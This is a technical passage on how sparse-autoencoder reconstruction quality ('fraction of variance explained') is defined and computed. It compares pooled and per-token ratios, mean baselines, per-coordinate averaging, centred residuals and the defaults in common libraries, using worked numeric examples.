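A simple average over batches also gives too much weight to a short final batch. If 10 tokens are left over after a hundred full batches of 4,096, those 10 tokens count as much as a full batch. Weighting batches by their number of tokens fixes this, but recovering the ratio of totals requires weighting them by variation. In an online post comparing definitions of the score, StefanHex quotes a line of evaluation code that joins the values from all batches into one list and takes the mean. The code has already done the division by then, so it can't recover the totals from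 that list.

The remedy is to keep the numerator and denominator as separate sums until the last batch and divide once.

### Bessel's correction

When statistical software estimates a variance from B observations, it often divides the sum of squared deviations by B − 1 instead of B. This adjustment, called Bessel's correction, compensates for measuring deviations from the sample mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does.

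The B − 1 correction cancels if the code applies it to both the numerator and the denominator. If the numerator is an ordinary mean squared error, divided by B, and the denominator comes from a variance function that divides by B − 1, the batch-centred FVU is multiplied by (B − 1)/B. PyTorch's variance function divides by B − 1 by default, while NumPy's divides by B.

For independently drawn tokens, this factor makes up for the shrinkage of the denominator, so the seemingly inconsistent divisors give a slightly better estimate. In the batch of tokens 1 and 3, the mean squared error is 3/2 = 1.5 and the corrected variance is 17/1 = 17, giving an FVU of 0.088 instead of 0.176. At B = 4,096 the difference is negligible. The correction helps little with batches of whole documents, because it assumes independent tokens. For the single document of 4,096 tokens in the earlier table, it would restore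 only 0.02% of the variance, when 20% is missing.

### Training means, running means and the decoder bias

Code can avoid both batch means and a second pass over the data by taking the mean from another source. Each choice of mean changes which prediction scores zero. The table shows the effect on dictionary A, with invented values for the training mean and the bias. The rows with batches use {1, 3} followed by {2, 4}, and every score uses a numerator and denominator summed over all the data before dividing.

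| Source of the mean | What scores 0 | Denominator | FVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation set, (10, 0) | The best constant guess | 84 | 0.929 |
| Each batch | A separate guess for each batch | 34 | 0.824 |
| Training set, (9, 0) | A constant guess made in advance | 88 | 0.932 |
| Running mean, including the current batch | A guess that changes during the evaluation | 59 | 0.898 |
| Running mean of earlier batches | A guess that changes during the evaluation | 134 | 0.955 |
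| Decoder bias, (8, 0) | The SAE with every direction switched off | 100 | 0.940 |

A training-set mean is the most defensible alternative to the evaluation mean, because it is computed without looking at the evaluation data and stays the same whichever text someone evaluates on. The denominator is larger than with μ, but the increase from estimating the mean on a finite sample is tiny, about one part in a million with a million independent training tokens. The increase is more serious when the evaluation text differs from the training text. If the training data were web pages and the evaluation data are computer code, the squared distance between the two means is added to the denominator for every token, which can raise the FVE even though the reconstructions are no better.

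Running means make the score depend on the order of the data. In the table, the FVE is below 0.929 when the running mean includes the current batch and above 0.929 when it uses only earlier batches. (The first batch has no earlier batches, so the calculation uses that batch's own mean.) The difference is large because there are only two batches. Over many shuffled batches, a running mean that weights all past tokens equally settles close to μ. One that gives older batches less weight keeps fluctuating, and on text sorted by topic it moves toward the current topic's mean, which again removes some of the between-batch variance. Code that starts its running mean at zero scores the first batch against a zero baseline.

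The decoder bias b is convenient because it comes with the SAE. A score relative to b measures how much of the error left by b alone the learned directions remove, which can be useful to know. But b is learned, so two SAEs evaluated on the same activations have different denominators. Moving b further from μ raises the score if the reconstructions stay equally good.

We have no reason to expect b to equal μ, even in a well-trained SAE. The average reconstruction is b plus the average contribution of the directions, which usually isn't zero because most SAEs allow only positive weights on their directions. Even if the average reconstruction matches μ exactly, b differs from μ by that contribution. Training can also move a bias that was initialised at the training mean.

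Some SAEs also have more than one constant that people might call the bias. The public SAEs that Li evaluated subtract the decoder bias before encoding and add the same vector after decoding. The SAE in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses separate vectors for the two steps, and the subtracted one starts at the training mean. When all directions are off, an SAE outputs only the vector added after decoding.

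## Combining tokens: one ratio or an average of ratios

Averaging the FVUs of batches can move the score a long way, even when every batch uses the correct mean. Some evaluation code goes further and forms a separate ratio for every token. The two calculations are

FVU_A = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

FVU_B = (1/N) Σ ( ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖² )

The names FVU_A and FVU_B come from a post by Stefan Heimersheim (StefanHex). FVU_A is the pooled centred FVU, and 1 − FVU_B is the per-token FVE. When he wrote it, SAEBench and the SAE training and evaluation library SAELens both used FVU_B.

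### Two averages of the same ratios

Write s² for a token's squared distance from the mean, ‖x − μ‖², and ρ for its error ratio, ‖x − x̂‖²/s². (Both letters had other meanings in the formulas for batches.) A token's squared error is then s²ρ, and with E for the average over tokens,

FVU_A = E[s²ρ] / E[s²]

FVU_B = E[ρ]

Both are averages of ρ. FVU_A weights each token by its squared distance from the mean, while FVU_B gives all tokens the same weight. The covariance of s² and ρ is E[s²ρ] − E[s²]E[ρ], so dividing by E[s²] and rearranging gives

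FVU_B = FVU_A − Cov(s², ρ) / E[s²]

This is the earlier identity for batches, with single tokens in place of batches. For dictionary A, the numbers are as follows.

| Token | s² | Squared error | ρ | Weight in FVU_A | Weight in FVU_B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.476 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.476 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.25 |

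The weighted average is 0.071 and the plain average is 0.275, so the FVE is 0.929 by the first formula and 0.725 by the second. The covariance is −4.275 and the average of s² is 21, which accounts for the gap between the averages, since 0.071 + 4.275/21 = 0.275. The covariance is negative because dictionary A does relatively worse on tokens near the mean. If it did relatively worse on tokens far from the mean, the per-token FVE would be the higher of the two.

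### Tokens near the mean

A single token with a small s² can dominate the per-token score. Suppose we add a fifth token with activation (10, 0.1), which dictionary A reconstructs as (9, 0.1). Its squared error is 1, no larger than for tokens 3 and 4. The new token moves the mean to (10, 0.02), so its squared distance from the mean is 0.0064 and its error ratio is 156. The average of the five ratios is 31.5, and the per-token FVE falls from 0.725 to −30.5. The pooled FVE only falls from 0.929 to 0.917. If a token lay exactly at the mean, its ratio would be undefined.

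This is less likely with real activations than in the two-coordinate example, because an activation near the mean has to be near it in every coordinate at once, which is rare when there are hundreds of them. If activations follow a normal distribution with equal variance in k independent directions, and the squared error is the same for every token, FVU_B is k/(k − 2) times FVU_A. This factor is 1.004 for k = 512, 1.25 for k = 10, and infinite for k = 2. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave as if k were smaller than d, but a few ordinary tokens should rarely distort the score as much as the fifth token does here.

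A positive per-token FVE does not prove that an SAE has learned anything about how tokens differ, because an SAE that outputs the same vector for every token can get one. If that vector is the mean μ, both scores are 0. Any other constant makes the pooled FVE negative, because μ is the constant with the smallest total squared error, but it can make the per-token FVE positive. For example, suppose the data are one-dimensional with values 0, 4 and 5, so the mean is 3. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1 and 4. Always guessing 4 gives squared errors of 16, 0 and 1, so the pooled FVE is 1 − 17/14 = −0.21. The three error ratios are 1.78, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.68, so the per-token FVE is 0.32.

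### The clustering comparison

Heimersheim encountered the two definitions while testing whether a high FVE is evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. He compared SAEs for Pythia-70M with k-means clustering, which sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with its group's mean. Each token uses exactly one group mean, so this is roughly an SAE with an L0 of 1. If such a crude method explained as much variance as an SAE, the SAE's high FVE would be weak evidence for sparse features.

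Heimersheim clustered activations from layers 3 and 4 into 4,096 or 16,384 groups, to match the number of directions in the SAEs. He computed the clustering scores himself and took the SAE scores from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their evaluation results. He first reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it.

Josh Engels, another interpretability researcher, could not reproduce this. His clustering on Pythia explained only 60% of the variance, or 72% with Heimersheim's formula. He noticed that the formula did not subtract the mean. Heimersheim agreed and posted his scores with and without subtracting it.

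| Layer | Clusters | FVE, zero baseline | FVE, mean baseline | Implied mean share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.889 | 0.857 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 0.902 | 0.874 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.804 | 0.720 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 0.826 | 0.751 | 0.30 |

The last column follows from the centring identity. As it should, it differs between the layers but not between the numbers of clusters.

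Heimersheim thought that a drop of 3 to 8 percentage points made little difference, and he listed the missing mean as the minor error. The major error, which Engels also pointed out, was that Heimersheim's clustering scores used FVU_A while the published SAE scores used FVU_B. Heimersheim marked the original claim as no longer true.

When he used the FVU_A definition for every point, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance, which is comparable to the simplest SAEs in the comparison but below the better ones, which often exceed 90%. Removing the largest principal components first and clustering what remained did roughly as well as the simplest SAEs. He now considers the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs, and he cautions that the Pythia-70M SAEs may be weak ones. On GPT-2, Engels found a clearer gap, with about 87% for clustering and 95% for an SAE with 32 active directions.

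The corrected range of 72–87% matches the range of the mean-baseline column above. The clustering scores had used FVU_A from the start, so only the missing mean had inflated them. The change of definition must therefore have affected the SAE scores. It apparently raised them, since it was the major correction and the better SAEs came out ahead. By the covariance identity, those SAEs had higher error ratios on tokens near the mean, as dictionary A does.

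As in the exchange between Marks and Bloom, the missing mean was a mistake, but a less obvious difference in the evaluation mattered more.

### Why the two scores are often proportional

Heimersheim then plotted FVU_A against FVU_B for several SAEs at layers 3 and 4. The two were approximately proportional within each layer, but their ratio differed between the layers. He concluded that using FVU_B to compare SAEs makes little difference as long as one is consistent.

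His explanation was that weighting tokens differently adds only noise and an overall scale factor, provided the SAE does not do systematically better or worse near the mean. But by the identity, if the error ratios don't depend on distance from the mean, the covariance is zero and the two scores are equal, with no scale factor. The ratio of the two scores differed between the layers, so it can't have been 1 in both, and in at least one of them the error ratios must have depended on distance from the mean.

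Proportional scores have a different cause. Dividing one formula by the other gives

FVU_B / FVU_A = E[ρ] × E[s²] / E[s²ρ]

The distances s² come from the activations, so they are the same for all SAEs at a layer. If one SAE's ρ is a fixed multiple of another's on every token, the multiple cancels, and both SAEs have the same ratio of FVU_B to FVU_A. The two scores therefore stay roughly proportional across SAEs as long as better SAEs reduce the error by about the same factor on every token.

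*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al.) gives evidence that this is roughly true. The experiment used pairs of SAEs of different sizes from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. It multiplied each token's squared error under the smaller SAE by a single constant and measured how well this predicted the squared error under the larger one. The predictions were good overall, but less so when the SAEs were further apart in size. However, the experiment left out the first 200 tokens of every text because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, so it does not cover the first token, where many models have their massive activations and s² is largest.

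The ratio depends on how error grows with distance from the mean. The next table gives the ratio for the distances in the four-token example, under four simple assumptions.

| A token's squared error is | FVU_B / FVU_A |
| --- | --- |
| The same for all tokens | 5.51 |
| Proportional to s | 2.35 |
| Proportional to s² | 1 |
| Proportional to s⁴ | 0.55 |

The distances in the example are very uneven, which makes these ratios extreme. If all tokens were equally far from the mean, the ratio in every row would be 1. The ratio can therefore differ between two layers because their activations have different spreads of distances, even if the SAEs at both layers fail in the same way. This means one cannot use the ratio measured at layer 3 to convert scores at layer 4.

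SAEs of different designs may also break the pattern within a layer. *Size Doesn't Matter* compares a standard SAE with its angle-based ones on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, and all have an overall FVE of about 0.77. It also sorts the tokens into quarters by the activation's distance from the decoder bias. The SAEs match on the three nearest quarters, but on the farthest one the standard SAE has an FVE of −184, against 0.33 and 0.25 for two angle-based versions. If designs can concentrate their errors on such different tokens, changing how tokens are weighted will affect their FVEs differently and can even reverse their ranking.

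Those figures do not fit together. If the overall FVE and the quarter's FVE were both per-token averages over the same tokens, a quarter at −184 would pull the overall value below −45, even with perfect reconstruction elsewhere. A pooled score of 0.77 would require the longest quarter to contain only about a thousandth of the total variation. The overall value probably comes from different tokens or a different calculation. The contrast between the designs may still be real, but we can't use these numbers to work out the covariance.

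### A bug or a second definition

Readers of Heimersheim's post disagreed about whether FVU_B is a real definition or a bug. One commenter said they would be very surprised if it were not a bug, since it is not a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be zero or close to zero. Another pointed to a line in SAELens that seemed to sum the numerator and denominator separately, and suggested filing a bug report if the library did otherwise elsewhere. Heimersheim replied that the line sums over the coordinates of each activation, and that the code divides before averaging over tokens. The second commenter accepted this and agreed that FVU_A is the more principled formula.

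Heimersheim also preferred FVU_A. He discussed the question with Lucius Bushnaq, and neither could think of a natural quantity that FVU_B measures. But he had the impression that people regard the two as alternative definitions to choose between, "rather than one being right and one being a bug." He contacted the SAEBench developers about changing the formula or offering both.

FVU_B is a legitimate measure of the average relative squared error in reproducing a token's deviation from the mean. If we subtract μ from every activation and its reconstruction, then divide both by the activation's distance from μ, every centred activation has length 1, and FVU_B is the mean squared error of the rescaled reconstructions. The rescaled deviations no longer average to zero, so a constant guess other than μ can have an FVU_B below 1.

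Whether the code has a bug then depends on what it was meant to compute. If it is described as computing an average relative error, returning FVU_B is correct. If it calls the same number "variance explained", at least the label is wrong, because the calculation does not compare the residuals with any variance. The label mattered in the clustering episode, because the name gave Heimersheim no reason to suspect that Neuronpedia's scores and his own were different quantities.

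The two are easy to confuse in code as well. Heimersheim's published script for the clustering runs computes both from the same two lists of squared distances, using the mean of the same 100,000 evaluation tokens. `FVU_conventional` averages each list and then divides, while `FVU_saebench` divides the lists element by element and then averages. Any gap between the two columns of his output therefore comes only from the order of averaging and dividing, not from batch means or a different sample of text.

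### Should every token count equally?

The best argument for FVU_B is that people usually want to know how well an SAE works on a typical token, while the pooled score can depend almost entirely on a handful of tokens with enormous activations. An activation's length also seems to have little effect on the network's output. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapping the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. It would be odd to give one token the weight of thousands because of a property that has so little effect on later layers.

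For example, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 explain 99.6% of the variance. But 97% of the variance lies along one dominant direction, and the SAEs leave about 14% of the remaining variance unexplained. Suppose for simplicity that each text has 128 tokens and that the dominant direction only separates the first token from the rest. Then the per-token score, FVU_B, would be about 0.11, much closer to 0.14 than the pooled 0.004. The per-token score would be more informative for someone interested in ordinary tokens.

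It falls short of 0.14 because the massive activations also pull the mean μ away from the ordinary tokens, which increases those tokens' squared distances from μ by about a quarter and lowers their error ratios. If the dominant direction had 99.9% of the variance, these squared distances would be about nine times as large, and an FVU of 0.33 on everything else would appear as an FVU_B of only about 0.04. In that case, an SAE with no active directions that always output the mean of the ordinary tokens would have a per-token FVE of about 0.88. Weighting tokens equally therefore does not prevent outliers from affecting the score, because they still influence the baseline.

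Equal weights don't give tokens equal influence either. In dictionary A's FVU_B, tokens 3 and 4 contribute 1.0 of the 1.1 total because they lie near the mean, which makes their denominators small. Their reconstructions aren't especially bad. Relative to the squared length of the activation, the error is 1.2% on token 3 and 10% on token 1, yet FVU_B counts token 3 as ten times worse. The argument from length therefore supports dividing each token's error by ‖x‖², as OpenAI's example code does, rather than by ‖x − μ‖². This also avoids the small denominators, but it brings back the zero baseline, which gives more favorable scores.

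Another way to limit the influence of massive activations is to remove the tokens that have them and pool the rest. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) does this for an uncentred FVE on five models. It drops the beginning-of-text token where a model has one, and every token whose squared length is more than 20 times the median for the layer. These are fewer than one token in a thousand, and excluding them changes the FVE by less than 0.03 in four of the models. In Qwen3-8B, they account for essentially all of the reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15, so a pooled score that included them would measure almost nothing else at those layers.

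Discarding tokens whose activations exceed a length threshold works better here than discarding tokens by position. From the middle layers of Qwen3-8B onwards, some texts have a second massive activation, often on a digit, which discarding only the first token would miss. The Qwen3-8B result differs from that of Delisle and Tan, whose SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly. Massive activations can thus make a pooled score misleadingly high or low, depending on the SAE.

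Pooling after exclusion keeps the ordinary meaning of variance explained. If the mean is also computed from the remaining tokens, the baseline fits them too. The exclusion threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the excluded tokens can still matter to the model, as Gao and colleagues found for first positions, but a separate score would cover them. Pooling after exclusion seems a better default than FVU_B, which weights tokens equally but depends heavily on which tokens lie close to the mean.

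## Combining dimensions, and centring the residual

Instead of writing out the formula, someone computing the score can call a regression function from a general-purpose library. These functions treat each of an activation's d coordinates as a separate regression target and, by default, usually average the d per-coordinate scores with equal weight. Functions named "explained variance" also centre the residual. The pooled centred FVE does not average per-coordinate scores or centre the residual.

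### One score per coordinate

For coordinate i, let Eᵢ be the squared error summed over all tokens, and Vᵢ the sum of squared distances from the coordinate's mean. The coordinate's score is 1 − Eᵢ/Vᵢ, and the per-dimension FVE is the plain average of these scores. For dictionary A:

| Coordinate | Eᵢ | Vᵢ | Score | Share of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 74 | 0.946 | 0.881 |
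| 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.119 |

The average is 0.873, compared with a pooled FVE of 0.929. Weighting each score by its coordinate's share of the variance gives 0.881 × 0.946 + 0.119 × 0.800 = 0.929, and this holds in general:

Σ Vᵢ(1 − Eᵢ/Vᵢ) / Σ Vᵢ = 1 − Σ Eᵢ / Σ Vᵢ

The pooled FVE is therefore the variance-weighted average of the coordinate scores, much as it weights tokens by their squared distance from the mean. It equals the per-dimension FVE, which is the unweighted average, if all coordinates have the same variance. So the per-dimension FVE is also the pooled FVE of standardised data, in which we divide each coordinate of the activations and reconstructions by that coordinate's standard deviation.

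### Rotating the axes

A rotation multiplies every vector by a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I. It turns the activation x into Qx, the reconstruction into Qx̂ and the mean into Qμ, so the residual becomes Q(x − x̂). For any vector v,

‖Qv‖² = vᵀQᵀQv = vᵀv = ‖v‖²

Every squared length in the pooled formula stays the same, and so does the score.

A rotation can change the per-dimension FVE. It preserves the sums of the Eᵢ and of the Vᵢ, but redistributes both among the coordinates, which changes the individual ratios. The next table gives the scores for dictionary A after turning the axes by 45°, and after instead turning them by about 17° in the other direction, which aligns them with the principal components of the four activations.

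| Axes | V₁, V₂ | E₁, E₂ | Scores | Per-dimension FVE | Pooled FVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 74, 10 | 4, 2 | 0.946, 0.800 | 0.873 | 0.929 |
| Turned by 45° | 20, 64 | 3, 3 | 0.850, 0.953 | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Principal components | 80.8, 3.2 | 3.8, 2.2 | 0.953, 0.313 | 0.633 | 0.929 |

The 45° turn gives the new coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The first residual, (1, 1), becomes (√2, 0), so its squared length is still 2 but all of it now falls on the first axis. The principal components give the lowest score because they isolate a direction with hardly any variance, and an error of 2.2 is large relative to that variance.

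This matters because the axes of the residual stream are partly arbitrary. In many models, we could rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it without changing the predictions. If we rotated the SAE too, it would make the same errors, but its per-dimension FVE would generally change. In practice, the axes aren't entirely arbitrary, since training tends to put massive activations in a few particular coordinates.

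### A few large coordinates, or a nearly constant one

Suppose one of 768 coordinates holds 97% of the variance and has an FVE of 0.999, while each of the others has an FVE of 0.80. The pooled FVE is 0.993, and the per-dimension FVE is 0.800.

In this case the per-dimension score is more informative about the ordinary coordinates, but only because the dominant direction lies along an axis. If a rotation spread that direction and everything else evenly over all 768 axes, every coordinate would score 0.993, and so would their average. So the per-dimension FVE can reveal the problem that Delisle and Tan describe when the variance is concentrated in single coordinates, but not when the same variance lies along a direction between the axes.

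A nearly constant coordinate causes the opposite problem, because the denominator of its FVE is close to zero. Suppose the four activations had a third coordinate with values 3.1, 2.9, 3.1 and 2.9, and dictionary A missed each by 0.2. The squared error would be 0.16 and the variation 0.04, so the coordinate's FVE would be −3. The per-dimension FVE would fall from 0.873 to −0.418, while the pooled FVE would only change from 0.929 to 0.927.

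SAE training does little to prevent such errors. The usual loss sums squared errors over the coordinates, so reproducing a coordinate that barely varies reduces the loss very little. Most dictionary directions also have a small component along that coordinate, so they add noise to it when they are active to reconstruct something else.

### When equal weights make sense

Equal weights are reasonable when each coordinate means something on its own and its scale is incidental. The clearest case is the activations inside a model's feed-forward layers, where each coordinate is the output of one neuron. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes would change what the model computes. A researcher who wants to know how well an SAE reproduces the typical neuron could reasonably weight all neurons equally. Even then, I would look at all the scores or their median before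 trusting the average, because one nearly constant neuron can badly distort it.

Equal weights are harder to justify for the residual stream. Averaging the scores over principal components would avoid dependence on the original axes, because the components rotate with the data. However, most components have little variance, so the average would mainly describe the directions in which the activations vary least.

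Equal weights can also be useful for groups of coordinates, such as the layers of a crosscoder, an SAE variant that reconstructs activations from several layers at once. If we joined these activations into one vector, the layer with the most variance would dominate the pooled score. Computing a pooled FVE for each layer avoids this, and rotations within a layer still don't affect the score. If the layers' scores are similar, their average is a fair summary, but otherwise it is better to report them separately.

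### The centred residual

The formula behind many "explained variance" functions is

1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

It looks like a restatement of the pooled centred FVE, but its numerator uses the centred residual, r − r̄, where r̄ is the mean of the residuals over the evaluation set. Applying the centring identity to the residuals instead of the activations, and dividing by the number of tokens, gives

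mean of ‖r‖² = mean of ‖r − r̄‖² + ‖r̄‖²

The mean squared residual is thus the residual variance plus the squared length of the mean residual. The pooled centred FVE includes both terms, while the formula with variances omits the second. The formula with variances therefore never gives a lower score than the pooled centred FVE, and the two scores are equal only when the mean residual is zero.

Dictionary A's residuals are (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 0). Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and two zero vectors, so the squared error falls from 6 to 2. The score is 1 − 2/84 = 0.976 instead of 0.929. If we added 100 to the first coordinate of every reconstruction, the score would still be 0.976, but the pooled FVE would be about −466.

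Centring the residual gives 0.976, the pooled FVE that dictionary A would have if we added r̄ to the SAE's output. This addition would remove the constant error without activating any more directions. Centring is sensible if one plans to make this correction, or cares only about how the reconstructions vary across tokens. But if someone inserts the uncorrected SAE into the language model, later layers receive the constant error on every token.

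The variance should be computed over tokens for each coordinate and then summed over coordinates, in both the numerator and the denominator. By default, the variance functions in NumPy and PyTorch instead flatten the array and subtract a single mean, taken over all tokens and coordinates. For dictionary A, this gives 1 − 4/284 = 0.986. The denominator is 284 rather than 84 because it includes the difference between the two coordinates' means, 10 and 0.

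### How an L1 penalty can cause a constant error

Many SAEs learn to use few directions because their training loss includes an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights fᵢ multiplied by a constant λ. This penalty also makes the weights of active directions too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose a direction of length 1 should have weight a on some token, and no other direction overlaps with it. Training then minimises

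(a − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, as long as a is larger than λ/2. A direction with a true weight of 10 gets a weight of 9 if λ = 2.

The residual then contains λ/2 times that direction on every token where the direction is active. The weights are never negative and always too small, so these errors all point the same way and don't cancel in the mean. If the direction is active on a fraction p of tokens, the mean squared error is pλ²/4 and the squared mean error is p²λ²/4. The constant part is therefore a fraction p of the error, which is all of it for a direction that is always active and 1% for one active on one token in a hundred.

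Dictionary A's error fits this pattern. Its average reconstruction is (9, 0) instead of (10, 0), as if the SAE reproduced the mean with an always-active direction and the penalty made that direction's weight too small by 1.

However, the penalty doesn't apply to the bias b, so if the mean residual isn't zero, training can usually reduce the squared error by shifting b without increasing the penalty. A fully trained SAE with a freely adjustable bias should therefore have almost no constant error on its training data. A constant error can remain if training stops early or the SAE has no such bias. It can also appear on new text, where directions are active more or less often than in training. Even when the bias compensates, the weights are still too small, so the two scores can match despite shrinkage.

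A more direct test is to ask how much longer or shorter the reconstructions should be. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the relative reconstruction bias γ for this, which is the number that minimises the mean of ‖x̂/γ − x‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

γ = Σ‖x̂‖² / Σ x·x̂

A γ below 1 indicates shrinkage. For dictionary A, γ is 402/440 = 0.914, and dividing every reconstruction by γ would reduce the squared error from 6 to 2.4. Comparing the average squared lengths of x̂ and x would not be a fair test of shrinkage, because the average is smaller for x̂ than for x in any imperfect SAE with γ = 1.

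On neuron activations from a one-layer language model, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* found γ below 1 for standard SAEs, and the shrinkage worsened as λ increased. Gated SAEs, which determine separately which directions are active and how large their weights are, had γ close to 1. The size of the effect varies a lot between settings. For SAEs trained on models that play board games, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) found γ of about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello.

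To test the weights, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and each token's set of active directions fixed, then searched for the non-negative weights that gave the smallest squared error. This increased the average weight in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest weights and need no penalty. The TopK reconstructions still improved. When *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test, the L1 SAE's weights rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, while the TopK SAE's average weight did not change.

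These experiments show that shrinkage occurs, but they don't report how much of the resulting error is constant. A centred-residual score would leave out only the constant part.

### Defaults in scikit-learn and torchmetrics

The Python machine-learning library scikit-learn has a function for each treatment of the residual. scikit-learn's *r2_score* uses the whole residual, and scikit-learn's *explained_variance_score* uses the centred one. Both average the coordinate scores with equal weight unless the user sets `multioutput='variance_weighted'`. Setting it to `'raw_values'` returns the separate scores. For dictionary A, the possible results are:

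| Function | Equal weights (default) | Variance-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `r2_score` | 0.873 | 0.929 |
| `explained_variance_score` | 0.900 | 0.976 |

Only `r2_score` with variance weighting gives the pooled centred FVE. The default `explained_variance_score` comes fairly close here only because two differences partly cancel. It centres the residual, which raises the first coordinate's score to 1, and it weights the coordinates equally, which gives the second coordinate more influence.

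The scikit-learn user guide recommends R² over explained variance in general, because explained variance ignores systematic offsets. In one of its examples, the true values are 1, 1 and −6 and the predictions are 2, 2 and −5. Every prediction is too high by 1, so the explained variance is a perfect 1.0, while R² is 0.908.

If a coordinate is constant in the evaluation data, its denominator is zero and its score is undefined. By default, both scikit-learn functions replace it with 1.0 for a perfect prediction and 0.0 otherwise. Setting `force_finite=False` returns NaN or minus infinity instead. In scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._regression*, a prediction counts as perfect if the numerator is zero. In `explained_variance_score`, the numerator is also zero when the prediction is wrong by a constant. If a neuron always outputs 0 and the SAE always reconstructs it as 5, `r2_score`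 gives 0.0 and `explained_variance_score` gives 1.0.

These replacements can noticeably change an equally weighted average. If a tenth of the neurons never fire on the evaluation text and the others average 0.80, the result is 0.72 when the silent neurons score 0 and 0.82 when they score 1. Variance weighting avoids this because it gives constant coordinates zero weight. The code tests whether the denominator is exactly zero, so a rounding error in the mean of a constant coordinate can leave it slightly above zero and produce a huge negative score.

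Torchmetrics, a library of evaluation scores for PyTorch, follows similar conventions. Lightning AI's *Explained Variance* gives the formula with the centred residual, equal weighting by default and the same `variance_weighted` option. It doesn't specify the score for constant targets. An earlier version of the function, in PyTorch Lightning's *Source code for pytorch_lightning.metrics.functional.explained_variance*, used the same 1-or-0 rule as scikit-learn. Lightning AI's *R2 Score*, which documents the R² function in torchmetrics, specifies a score of 0 for nearly constant targets.

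scikit-learn takes the true values first, while torchmetrics takes the predictions first. Swapping them changes the denominator, which for dictionary A would lower the default `r2_score` from 0.873 to 0.723.

Torchmetrics' `ExplainedVariance` also accepts arrays with more than two dimensions. It treats the first dimension as samples and each combination of the remaining indices as a separate target. If the activations are arranged by text, position and coordinate, the function computes a separate mean and d scores for each position. When every text starts with the same special token, the activation at the first position is identical across texts, so all d targets there are constant. Flattening texts and positions into a single list of tokens before calling the function avoids this.

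## What common libraries and papers compute

Researchers who train SAEs usually compute the score with an SAE library's own code, not with scikit-learn or torchmetrics. Libraries differ in the baseline, mean, averaging and residual they use, and papers report the results under names such as "explained variance". In the tables below, "not stated" means that the definition or documentation doesn't specify a choice, although the code may.

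### Libraries

Bloom's training code for the GPT-2 small SAEs later grew into SAELens, so the table lists it separately from the SAELens evaluation code that StefanHex described. The Kempner Institute's *Metrics for Dictionary Learning* documents Overcomplete, a general dictionary-learning library. The saev package trains SAEs on image models, and *Module saev* is an early version of its documentation.

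| Tool | Version or date | Baseline | Source of the mean | Tokens | Dimensions | Residual | Preprocessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom's training log | 2024 | Zero | None needed | Probably one ratio per token | Summed | Not stated | Not stated |
| SAELens, evaluation code | Before March 2025 | Mean | Not stated | One ratio per token, then averaged | Summed | Whole | Not stated |
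| SAEBench | Beta, December 2024 | Mean | Not stated | One ratio per token, then averaged | Summed | Whole | Not stated |
| Overcomplete, `r2_score` | Undated | Mean | The array passed in | Not stated | Not stated | Whole, if it is the usual R² | None stated |
| saev | Undated | No FVE, only MSE | None needed | Averaged | Not stated | Whole | Optional centring and rescaling |

Bloom's training log uses a baseline of zero, while the later SAELens evaluation code uses the mean activation. For dictionary A, averaging per-token ratios gives 0.968 with the zero baseline and 0.725 with the mean baseline. Bloom's published values come from the zero-baseline calculation, although subtracting the mean changed them very little.

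The line of evaluation code that StefanHex quoted joins the batches with PyTorch's `torch.cat`. That function cannot join single numbers, so each batch must supply an array, which fits his reading that the array holds one value per token. Every token then has equal weight, even if the final batch is short. It is less clear which mean the code uses. His formula uses the mean of the whole dataset, but code that divides batch by batch must either compute that mean in an earlier pass over the data or use the mean of the current batch.

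Using batch means can raise or lower a per-token FVE but can only lower a pooled one. If tokens 1 and 3 are in one batch and tokens 2 and 4 are in the other, dictionary A's per-token FVE rises from 0.725 to 0.824, because tokens 3 and 4 no longer have tiny denominators.

The documentation of Overcomplete's `r2_score` doesn't specify how the function combines coordinates, so dictionary A could score 0.929 (pooled) or 0.873 (per-dimension). The example in the Kempner Institute documentation doesn't show which version the function uses, because both should return roughly −1. It uses 100 random vectors with ten coordinates and 100 unrelated random vectors as their reconstructions, so the squared error should be about twice the variance.

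Rescaling one coordinate would distinguish the pooled score from the per-dimension score. Multiplying the first coordinate of dictionary A's activations and reconstructions by 100 raises the pooled score from 0.929 to 0.946 but leaves the per-dimension score at 0.873.

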